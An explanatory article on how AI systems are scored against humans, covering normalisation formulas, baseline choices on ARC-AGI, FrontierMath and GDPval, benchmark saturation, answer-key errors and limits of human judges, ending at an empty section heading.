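# Scoring AI Against Humans: Why High Scores Become Hard to Interpret, and How to Test Whether People Understand AI Outputs

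## What it means to score an AI against humans

AI developers, researchers and journalists often describe an AI system's abilities by comparing it with people. For example, they might report that a model beats 90% of the candidates on an exam, plays a video game at twice the level of a professional, or finishes a programming job that would take an engineer a day. Each of these is a human-comparison score, a number that measures an AI system's performance relative to that of a group of people. These scores are popular because a raw score on an unfamiliar test means little to an outsider, while everyone has some idea of what a person can do.

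In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined learning that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455. He thought that we would still have no idea what the AI could do. An IQ score is informative about people because psychologists have found that people who score 130 tend to do better in school and in demanding jobs than people who score 90. Nobody has such data for an AI that scores 6,455. Bostrom wrote that the system might be a bundle of special-purpose routines that solve typical test questions and can do little else.

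On the usual IQ scale, the average person scores 100 and each standard deviation, the common measure of spread, is 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best scorer among eight billion people would be near 195. A score of 6,455 is more than 420 standard deviations above the average, so there are no people near that level to compare it with.

But the trouble starts at much more ordinary scores. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. They argue that this tells us little about the models' wider abilities, because the link between puzzle-solving and other abilities is at best a fact about humans. A model with an IQ of 120 can solve the puzzles, but finding out what else it can do requires new measurements on AI systems.

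### The four parts of a score

Any score that compares an AI with humans depends on four things: a set of tasks, a group of people who did those tasks, a way of judging the answers, and a formula that turns the results into one number. Changing any of them can change the score, even if the AI stays the same.

The Visual Question Answering Challenge, which tests AI systems with open-ended questions about images, is a simple case. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), the best model that year reached 84.3% accuracy, against a human baseline of about 80%. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks, under stated conditions. Here the tasks are the questions, the people are those whose answers produced the 80%, and judging means marking each answer for accuracy. The simplest formula divides the AI's result by the human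 one, which puts the model at about 105% of human performance.

### The main formulas

The percentage-of-human-performance formula only works if a score of zero means something like "no ability", and on many tests it doesn't. A person who guesses on a four-option exam gets about a quarter of the questions right, and some video games give negative points.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) compares AI systems across old Atari games that award points in quite different amounts. One option was to divide each score by that of an agent that presses buttons at random. But random play earns almost nothing in Freeway, so scores of 10 to 20 points turned into thousands, while in Asteroids no learning agent's ratio exceeded 1.

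The formula that became standard uses random play and a human player together. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, set it out when they presented DQN, a program from Google DeepMind that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image and the score:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{AI} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

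The formula scores random play at 0% and the human, a professional games tester, at 100%. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists the raw scores for 57 games, and four of these games show how the formula behaves. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Plain percentage of human | Human-normalised score |
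|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 385.5 | 1,264% | 1,333% |
| Skiing | −17,098.1 | −4,336.9 | −13,062.3 | 301% | 32% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 4,753.3 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Video Pinball | 16,256.9 | 17,667.9 | 196,760.4 | 1,114% | 12,793% |

The game Skiing provides the strongest reason to use the formula. DQN skied far worse than the human tester, but because all the scores are negative, dividing its score by the tester's would give three times human performance. Subtracting the random-play score from both before dividing gives a sensible 32%.

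Video Pinball is the best argument against this formula. The tester beat random play by only 1,411 points, so every further 1,411 points that an AI collects add another 100% to its score. The 12,793% is so high largely because the tester did barely better than chance. The same paper also tested agents from starting points taken from a human expert's games. In that test, the human averaged 15,641 points on Video Pinball and random play averaged 20,452. The denominator is then negative, and DQN, with more than 154,000 points, would get about −2,785%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives a version of the formula that ignores the sign of the denominator. This makes DQN's score positive, but on these figures the human would score −100% instead of 100%.

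Researchers also have to combine the scores from 57 games into one figure. DQN's mean score was about 228%, while its median score, from the middle game in the ranking, was about 79%. The same results therefore put DQN either well above the human tester or somewhat below, depending on the average used, and a headline is unlikely to mention that choice. A few games with very high percentages pull the mean up. The median is less affected by these games, but it doesn't reveal failures like Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN scored no points.

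The choice of human matters even more than the choice of average. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, applied the usual formula to the human world records for 58 of the games and got a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, the leading Atari agent they examined, had a median of about 200% when the tester's scores were set as 100%, but its published scores gave a median of 4.2% when the world records were. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the tester's scores as fixed references for 26 games, including 30.5 points for Breakout.

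Other formulas avoid such fractions. A percentile is the percentage of people whom the AI outscored. If 1,000 people sit an exam and the AI outscores 900 of them, it is at the 90th percentile, whether it beat those 900 by one mark or by fifty. A win rate is the percentage of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge, often an expert in the field, prefers the AI's work to a person's. If the judge reads 50 pairs of reports and picks the AI's report 30 times, the win rate is 60%.

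A time horizon scores an AI in units of time instead of marks. It is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which a fitted curve predicts the AI will have a stated chance of success, usually 50%. An AI that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, about half of two-hour tasks and few day-long tasks has a 50% time horizon of roughly two hours.

### How the numbers reach the public

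Most people see human-comparison scores in charts. A better-known example is Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, which has one line for each of a dozen or so skills, with data from 1998 to 2023. Human performance is a flat line at zero. Each skill's line starts at −100, the score of an early AI system, and rises towards the human line, in many cases crossing it. Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) used an earlier version to show general readers how fast AI had developed. It explained that a line above zero means the AI scored more points than the humans who took the same test.

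The numbers come from Contextual AI's *Plotting progress in AI*, a 2023 article by Douwe Kiela and three co-authors, who also give their formula:

$$\frac{\text{AI} - \text{human}}{|\text{starting point} - \text{human}|}$$

The starting point is the best result in the paper that introduced the test. Its value in the formula is −1. Our World in Data multiplies the formula's values by 100, so the starting point becomes −100.

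This makes scores above the zero line hard to compare. Suppose people get 90% on each of two tests and a new AI gets 95% on both. The starting system got 50% on the first test, so the AI scores 5/40, or +12.5 on the chart. On the second test the starting system got 85%, which gives the AI 5/5, or +100. A reader comparing the two lines will think AI has surpassed people by much more in the second skill, but the scores differ only because the starting system was better on that test. The slopes have a similar problem. Our World in Data concedes in an endnote that a line looks steep partly because researchers began comparing machines with people late, when machines were already improving quickly.

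The labels on the lines are also broader than the tests. "Predictive reasoning" is HellaSwag, a test of whether a model can predict how a short scenario continues. "Nuanced language interpretation" is SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks. Our World in Data documents all of this beneath the chart, and the 2022 article has another endnote with a warning that AI models can fail in surprising ways outside the tests. The chart isn't dishonest, but someone who sees only the picture gets the formula's output and a broad name for the tasks, without learning who the humans at zero were or how anyone judged the answers.

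Some measures of AI progress do not start from human performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capability scale. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* later added groups of people to that scale. It finds that, on technical and scientific tests, the leading models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It also notes that the human data behind these dates are sparse and that researchers collected them inconsistently.

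### Answer keys and human judges

Tests differ in who or what decides that an answer is good, and this difference matters more as AI improves. Some tests have an answer key, a fixed standard that a program can apply without understanding the subject. Atari games keep score automatically. On HumanEval, a programming test that appears in the Our World in Data chart, a computer runs the model's code to check whether it works. People usually write the key and can make mistakes in it, but they do that work once, in advance.

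Other tests need people to judge each answer. There is no list of correct answers for a legal brief, a research plan or advice to a patient, so somebody has to read and assess the work, which is slow and expensive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites as an advantage of its method that it needs no crowd of volunteers to supply judgments, unlike Elo ratings (a system from chess that computes a rating from many head-to-head results). Developers also use language models as judges, as Contextual AI observed in 2023. This saves labour, but someone then has to check that the model judges well, usually by comparing its verdicts with those of people.

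This raises two questions. What can we conclude about an AI from a high human-comparison score? And can people still understand and check the work behind that score? The first question is about statistics and the second is about human oversight, but for any test with human judges, the answer to the first depends on the answer to the second.

An AI that is far better than human experts can get the same win rate as one that is only their equal, if the judge often can't tell which report is better. Suppose the first AI's reports are better than the experts' in 95 of 100 pairs. A judge who always recognises the better report will give this AI a win rate of 95%. A judge who recognises it in only 40% of the pairs, and tosses a coin for the rest, will give it about 68% (38 wins from the pairs the judge understands and 30 from the coin tosses). Now suppose the second AI's reports are better in only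 half of the pairs but always read more smoothly than the experts'. If the judge again understands 40% of the pairs, and picks the smoother report four times out of five in the rest, this AI also gets 68% (20 wins from the pairs the judge understands and 48 from the rest). To tell the two AIs apart, one would have to know how much the judge understood.

Answer keys avoid this problem, but only for work where somebody already knows the answer or a machine can check it. A proof-checking program can confirm a proof that no mathematician can follow, which is verification (establishing that an output is correct) without comprehension (grasping it well enough to restate it and use it). A research plan or a legal strategy has no such checker. As AI systems take on more work of that sort, at a level above the people who used to do it, more of their scores will depend on judges who could not have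 produced the work themselves.

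## Which humans, working under which conditions

"Human level" depends on which human score somebody chooses for the comparison. Suppose ten people try the same 100 puzzles. They solve 50 each on average and the best of them solves 70, but each puzzle is solved by at least one of them. An AI that solves 80 does better than the average person and the best person but worse than the ten pooled, who get 100, so the AI's developer and its critics can both quote a correct comparison.

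Pooling ten people's answers counts a puzzle as solved if any one of them got it, even if the other nine were sure of a different answer, whereas a team has to agree on one answer. Who the ten people are also matters. The Atari agent Rainbow, for example, scored very differently when measured against a professional tester than against the world records.

The same people also score differently under different conditions. Someone with a 50% chance of solving a puzzle on each try solves it 75% of the time if the rules allow two independent tries. People also do better with more time, a computer or a library. Pay affects how hard people try, which is a concern for any baseline that relies on paid testers, such as the research organisation METR's timings of people doing software tasks.

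### ARC-AGI-2: a 100% that nobody scored

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests in AI reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change that follows an unstated rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The usual figure for human performance on these puzzles is 100%.

The 100% means that for every puzzle in the final set, at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within their first two attempts. It isn't any one person's score. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 407 members of the public on 1,848 candidate test grids, of which each participant tried about 33 on average. The Foundation dropped every puzzle that didn't meet the two-person standard, so the figure had to be 100%.

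A rule like this gives little information about how well a typical person does. If nine people try each puzzle and each has a 50% chance of solving it, about 98% of the puzzles will have two or more solvers. If each person has only a 30% chance, about 80% will. Once the organisers discard the other puzzles, the panel scores 100% in both cases, although a typical person would solve only 50% of the original set in the first case and 30% in the second.

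The actual averages were higher. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by puzzle. Both figures seem to include the easy puzzles that the Foundation set aside for training, so people probably did worse on the sets used to score AI systems. On the other hand, participants got $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They could earn the most by quickly abandoning hard puzzles, so the averages may understate what people could do with a reason to persist.

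The human figures for the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, were measured differently. Two people tried its private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. Online crowd workers in a separate study, H-ARC, averaged about 64% on a public set. The second version is harder for people, although comparing the 98% with the 100% would suggest that it is slightly easier. People could solve many of the old puzzles almost instantly, while the new ones took 2.7 minutes on average.

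AI systems now score between the two human figures for ARC-AGI-2, 66% and 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in this year's contest got 91.25% on the private puzzles. Whether that is far above human level or below it depends on which figure is used.

### ARC-AGI-3: counting moves

The Foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. As well as asking whether the AI finishes, the test counts its actions, meaning the moves it makes in the game. Thinking is free. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each level that the AI completes:

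$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, an AI that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. The ARC Prize Foundation squares the ratio of human to AI actions because it considers 50% too generous a score for an AI that needs twice as many actions as a person (technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

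An AI that needs fewer actions than the person scores above 100%, but ARC Prize caps each level at 115%. An AI that takes 19 actions gets 111%. The formula gives 123% for 18 actions, so 18, 10 and 2 actions all earn 115%. (The formula printed in the technical report squares the cap too, which would allow 132%, but the report's text and the documentation both give 115%.) ARC Prize caps the score because an AI might stumble on a shortcut, and a score of 10,000% on one level would outweigh the rest of the game.

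Nor can the extra 15% lift a whole game above 100%. It can only make up for weaker levels. Later levels also count for more: in a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Imagine that the human baseline is 20 actions on every level, and that an AI takes 10 on each of the first four and 40 on the last. It has used 80 actions in total against the human's 100, but its score is

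$$\frac{(1+2+3+4)\times 115\% + 5\times 25\%}{15} = 85\%$$

An AI that takes 10 actions on all five levels gets 100%, the same as one that merely equals the human throughout.

When the test came out, the human baseline was the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made the baseline depend too much on luck, since an early guess could lock a player out of the shortest route. The baseline is now the median player, or the one just below the middle if the number of players is even. On a level where the second-best player took 12 actions and the median player took 20, an AI that takes 20 would have scored 36% under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one. AI systems were scoring below 1% at the time of the switch, so the new baseline, together with a rise in the cap from 100% to 115%, added only about half a percentage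 point to their scores.

ARC Prize's "median player" is also the median only among people who completed the level, and many didn't. In its results for the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). More than half of the players finished in only six of the games. Only two of the twelve people who played sp80 finished it, so the baseline for its last level rests on those two. The public games are also easier than the private ones. An AI that scores 100% has therefore done better than a typical member of the public, who would often have got stuck.

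The conditions also differ between people and machines. *VISTA* (2026) reports that human players had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard cutoff at 30. The AI has no such time limit, but the Foundation stops it once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Some of the people who failed might have finished with another half hour.

An AI's score can also depend heavily on the conditions it works under. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference was the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote down. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the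 higher score to this second harness.

The standard harness seems a little unfair to the model, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The harness that preserves reasoning is arguably closer to the conditions that people had. But the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since all of them get the same interface. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

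### Forty mathematicians and 23 questions

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had no human baseline when it came out. In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to establish one. About forty people took part, including outstanding undergraduates and specialists who had a PhD or were working towards one. They formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 questions, and could search the internet and write code but not use generative AI. The best teams won prizes of $400 to $1,000, and everyone else got $150.

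Seven questions were general ones that a strong undergraduate could attempt. The other sixteen were research-level problems in four fields, which the organisers picked to suit the participants' backgrounds. Epoch AI deliberately favoured the humans in this way because no mathematician knows all the fields that FrontierMath covers, and it wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge.

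The AI was o4-mini, an OpenAI model that was then among the best on the benchmark. It solved 5 of the 23 questions. Whether it beat the humans depends on how one counts them:

| Human baseline | Human score | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% |
| Best team | 26% | 22% |
| Any of the eight teams | 35% | 22% |
| Average team, adjusted to the full benchmark | 30% | 37% |
| Any of the eight teams, adjusted to the full benchmark | 52% | 37% |

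The model beat the average team by less than one question, which could reasonably be called a tie. Epoch AI thought the average team was too low a standard because no team had specialists in all four fields. But counting a question as solved if any team solved it gives the humans up to eight attempts, compared with one for the model.

The last two rows try to correct for difficulty. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark, so Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the benchmark. The same correction puts o4-mini at 37%, but its measured score on the full benchmark was 19%. The method nearly doubles the model's score, so it probably inflates the human scores too. The adjusted score also puts o4-mini above the 30% human baseline, while the measured score puts it well below. Epoch AI had doubts about the adjustment too, but still settled on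 a human baseline somewhere between 30% and 50%.

Time limits also weaken the comparison. The model spent 5 to 20 minutes on each problem. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, and a team that worked on all 23 questions in turn would have had under 12 minutes for each. If people had been given a week instead of an afternoon, they might have scored much higher.

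AI systems have since passed every figure in the table. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest set, Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem no AI had solved, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). This result is also pooled, but across AI systems, and means that at least one of them has solved each Tier 4 problem at least once.

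The old human scores are not exactly comparable with the new scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the competition took place before that. Still, the revision is unlikely to account for a gap as large as the one between 52% and 87%.

### Is "superhuman" a useful word?

In 2017 researchers compared CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, with four radiologists, and it did better than three of them. Few people are radiologists, so the program could outperform more than 99% of people at this task. Going by this tiny sample, it was also better than about three quarters of radiologists. Whether that makes it superhuman is unclear. If superhuman means better than every practicing radiologist, and only one could still beat the program, it would become superhuman when that radiologist retired,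 even though the program hadn't changed.

Cost further complicates the comparison. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, well above the crowd workers' average, but at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. People will do such puzzles for a few dollars, so the model can be called superhuman in accuracy but not in cost. For these reasons, some writers on AI would rather drop the word "superhuman" and ask narrower questions. They would ask when a novel by an AI will first appear on the *New York Times* bestseller list, which people can look up, rather than when an AI will write novels as well as a human, which people could argue about endlessly.

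"Superhuman" has a clear meaning in chess. The best programs are rated hundreds of points above any human, and they would still be stronger whichever player was chosen and however much prize money or thinking time that player was given. Even in games, though, the word applies only to a particular task. Researchers have beaten strong Go programs with odd strategies that would not fool a good human player. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019, but under rules that allowed only a small selection of the game's characters.

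"Superhuman" is vague mainly while an AI performs better than the average person but worse than the best expert with plenty of time. An AI's performance can stay in that range for years. In the Rosetta Stone mapping of human groups, leading models passed domain experts roughly three years after they passed average humans. On FrontierMath, o4-mini scored above some human baselines and below others, so whether it counted as superhuman depended on the baseline used. Claude Fable 5 scores above all of them, so it counts as superhuman whichever one is used.

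### What a sound baseline needs

Most published baselines don't include enough detail for readers to make these distinctions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests that combine images and language. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, 47 of them as a number. Only one stated a time limit for the human participants.

A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found similar problems across AI evaluation. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites three of them: researchers use small groups of whoever is easy to recruit, give people and models different test questions, and leave out the uncertainty in the results. The second problem is easy to miss. If people answer only 50 of the 1,000 questions the model answers, those 50 may be easier than the rest.

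*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how they recruited participants, how many took part and what qualifications they had. It also asks developers to describe the testing conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and supply another point of comparison, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgment of experts. These details let readers see what "human" means in a given report, although they don't make up for a small sample.

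Romero and colleagues want to go further and replace the convenient sample with the whole population of the world. They rate the difficulty of a question by the share of all people, *p*, who would answer it correctly:

$$\text{level} = -\log_B(p)$$

With *B* set to 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. An AI's level would then mean the same thing on every test. The weak step is finding *p*, since nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. The researchers give a language model the results of a known group, such as schoolchildren in an international study, and ask it to estimate how everyone else would do. They checked this method by predicting the results of larger groups from those of subgroups, and the best versions had low errors. But this check used existing test data, so it can't show that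 the estimates hold for people who haven't taken such tests.

### Tasks with no human score

On the hardest tasks, even a careful researcher with a large budget will struggle to find people to test. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The current version has 338 problems. If each took one working day, attempting them all once would take well over a year of specialists' time and give only one human answer per problem.

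For some newer tests, a human baseline is not possible. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in a language that lets a computer check the proof. The human score at the start was zero, so expressing an AI's score as a percentage of human performance would mean dividing by zero.

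djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls frontier AI superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. There is a good case for this, because the human side of the comparison is as strong as it could be: every mathematician who ever tried the problem, with no time limit. On the AI side the picture is less tidy. Some of the recent solutions came from AI alone and others from people with heavy AI assistance, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which an Anthropic employee found with the company's internal models.

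Like the 100% on ARC-AGI-2, the zero comes from how the organisers chose the problems. ARC Prize kept puzzles that people had solved, and the Erdős test consists of problems that people hadn't. Some of the 68 may have stayed open because they are extremely hard, and others because few mathematicians spent much time on them. An AI that solves ten of them has done something no person had, but we can't infer from the result how long a good mathematician would have needed.

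## Why scores stop separating systems near the top

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard science questions on which experts with a PhD score about 65%. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists the scores of six recent models on it, all between 92.6% and 96.0%. Astra got 96.0% and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash got 94.5%. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, the same announcement lists 97.6% for Astra and 36.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The two models may be about equally good at GPQA-style science questions, but their GPQA scores don't show how far apart they are on other tasks.

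GPQA Diamond is saturated: the best systems score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that independently tests AI models, dropped it from its overall index for this reason. Scores bunch together near the top for several unrelated reasons, and fixing one often doesn't help with the others.

### Too few failures

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, present OpenAI's test of professional work, in which experts compare an AI's work with a person's. Its public part has 220 tasks. Suppose an AI wins all 220 comparisons. It may still lose now and then, because a system that rarely loses can get through 220 tasks without a loss by luck. If its true loss rate is *r* and the tasks are independent, the chance of a perfect score is $(1-r)^{220}$. Setting that chance to 5%, a common threshold for calling a result unlikely, gives

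$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/220} \approx 1.4\%$$

Any loss rate from zero up to about 1.4% is therefore compatible with a perfect score. Systems within that range can be very different in use:

| True loss rate | Chance of a perfect score on 220 tasks | Expected losses in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35% | 5% | 13,500 |
| 0.5% | 33% | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 100 |

More tasks would help, but grading them takes a long time. Showing that the loss rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 comparisons without a single loss. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts took more than an hour on average to grade one comparison, so one grader working full time would need well over a year.

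A few wrong answers are not much more useful for ranking systems than none. On GPQA Diamond, Astra scored 96.0% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 92.6%, the lowest of the six scores. They are about seven questions apart. If we treat the questions as a random sample of all such questions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 4.5 percentage points, which is more than the 3.4 points between them. Only the two dozen or so questions that at least one of the two models got wrong can help to rank them. Esposito and Zhang (2026) formalize this in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. In their model, a question separates the best systems most sharply when its difficulty is close to their ability. Questions that all the systems answer correctly or all fail don't help to rank them.

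A perfect score is also a poor guide to performance on harder tasks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws of the previous three months, partly because the models might have seen the older ones in training. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Some of the drop may be because the newer flaws were unfamiliar. Astra's score was about seven times its predecessor's on the new version, compared with about 1.3 times on the original.

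### Wrong answers in the key

A test's ceiling can also lie below 100% if its answer key contains errors, and near that ceiling the system with the higher score may be the worse one. If the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, a system that answers every question correctly scores 98%. A weaker system that fails ten of the other questions, but gives the same wrong answer as the key on all 20, scores 99%. This could happen because the model learned the same misconception as the person who wrote the key, or because the key was in its training data.

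Real tests can have errors in far more than 2% of their questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for the AI models of the time. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of the full set. Outside specialists reviewed the questions, AI models made eight attempts at each to reproduce the official answer, and in-house experts weighed the results. The team passed only 668 questions unchanged. They corrected another 1,143, using proposals from two independent teams of experts. They labelled the remaining 689 uncertain, often because settling them required expertise the reviewers lacked or assumptions the question didn't state.

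One of the faulty questions concerned speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a second model draft words, which the first then accepts or rejects. The question was how often the first model accepts a draft if both models are the same. The answer key gave a rate slightly below 100% because of rounding differences in the hardware. The reviewers changed this to 100%, reasoning that the question was about the method rather than the hardware. An engineer might still defend the old answer, and either answer from a model would be consistent with a good understanding of the subject.

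For some of the 1,143 corrected questions, the experts changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect anyone's score. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer changed. After the corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the whole test, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. A gain of 38 points on those questions lifts the total by 10 points if they make up about 26% of the test. Most of the other models' scores imply nearly the same share. If all those changes altered the correct answer, a system that knew everything would have scored only about 74% on the original exam. The true ceiling is probably higher, since some changes only repaired the wording. Still, Astra's 65% with tools may be much closer to the ceiling than it looks.

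The corrections changed the scores more than the ranking. Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed in first place, but its lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, and one of the company's Qwen models was among those tested. It gained 8.2 points, about as much as the others, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured it. A more serious concern is that AI models helped to find the errors. They can miss a wrong answer in the benchmark when they make the same mistake themselves, so the remaining errors may be ones that give systems credit for repeating them.

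This problem gets worse as tests get harder, because fewer people can check the answer key. FrontierMath, with its many revised problems, is another example.

### Percentiles run out of people

More questions and a perfect key would not help a score that ranks an AI among people. Bostrom's imaginary IQ of 6,455 was an extreme case, but people become scarce at much lower scores, as the usual bell curve for IQ shows for a world population of eight billion:

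| IQ | Share of people above it | Expected number of living people above it |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 195 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
| 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0 |

In practice, a test maker who tries the questions on 2,000 people can expect about three to score above 145 and probably none above 160. Higher scores, such as 195, come from extending the curve past the data, and nobody can check whether real scores follow the curve that far.

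Percentiles reach their limit as soon as the AI beats the best person in the group. Two AIs that both outscore all 1,000 candidates in an exam get the same percentile, even if one makes ten times as many mistakes as the other. With four radiologists, as in the CheXNet comparison, only five results are possible, from beating none of them to beating all four. Enlarging the group raises the limit only until the group includes the best person alive.

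### Judges who disagree

When a test has no answer key, the judges can determine the point at which scores stop separating systems. For GDPval, the best-known test of this kind, Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For the 220 public tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without knowing which came from a person. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

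The best model in that first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By April 2026 the scores were much higher, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026):

| Model | Wins or ties against human experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

These appear to be the latest scores against human experts. OpenAI didn't include GDPval in the table of professional tests it published with GPT-6 Astra in September.

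When two graders judged the same work in the original study, they agreed 71% of the time. This figure allows an estimate of how often a grader is right. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better, that each judge recognises it with probability *q*, and that the judges err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71, \quad \text{which gives} \quad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.42}}{2} \approx 0.82$$

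If an AI's work is better than the expert's on every task, a judge who is right 82% of the time will pick the AI's work 82% of the time, so the AI will appear to lose nearly one comparison in five. An AI that is better on 90% of the tasks would score about 76%. The ten-point gap between the two AIs' true win rates shrinks to about six points in their scores.

Five of the six scores from April lie within three points of 82%. That may be a coincidence, because OpenAI counts ties as successes and the calculation doesn't include them. If the graders had called 10% of the pairs ties, GPT-5.5's 84.9% would include only 74.9% outright wins. But GPT-5.5 Pro scored slightly below plain GPT-5.5 on GDPval, although it did better on the hardest FrontierMath problems (39.6% against 35.4%). This is another hint that GDPval no longer separates these models well.

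The 82% is also uncertain, because some pairs are easier to judge than others. Suppose that every judge gets 42% of the pairs right, and the rest are so close that judges can only guess at random. Two judges will agree on all the clear pairs and half of the close ones, so they will again agree 71% of the time, but each judge will now be right only 71% of the time. Judges who share a bias, such as a preference for attractive formatting, can agree often and be wrong together, so their accuracy may be even lower.

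However, the 71% dates from when the best models and the experts were close. If an AI's work becomes obviously better, judges will agree more often and the ceiling will rise, as long as they can follow the work well enough to see that it is better. Using a panel of judges also raises the ceiling. If a win requires at least two of three independent judges to prefer the AI, and each is right 82% of the time, an AI that is better on every task would win about 92% of its comparisons.

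### Does a win rate have an upper limit?

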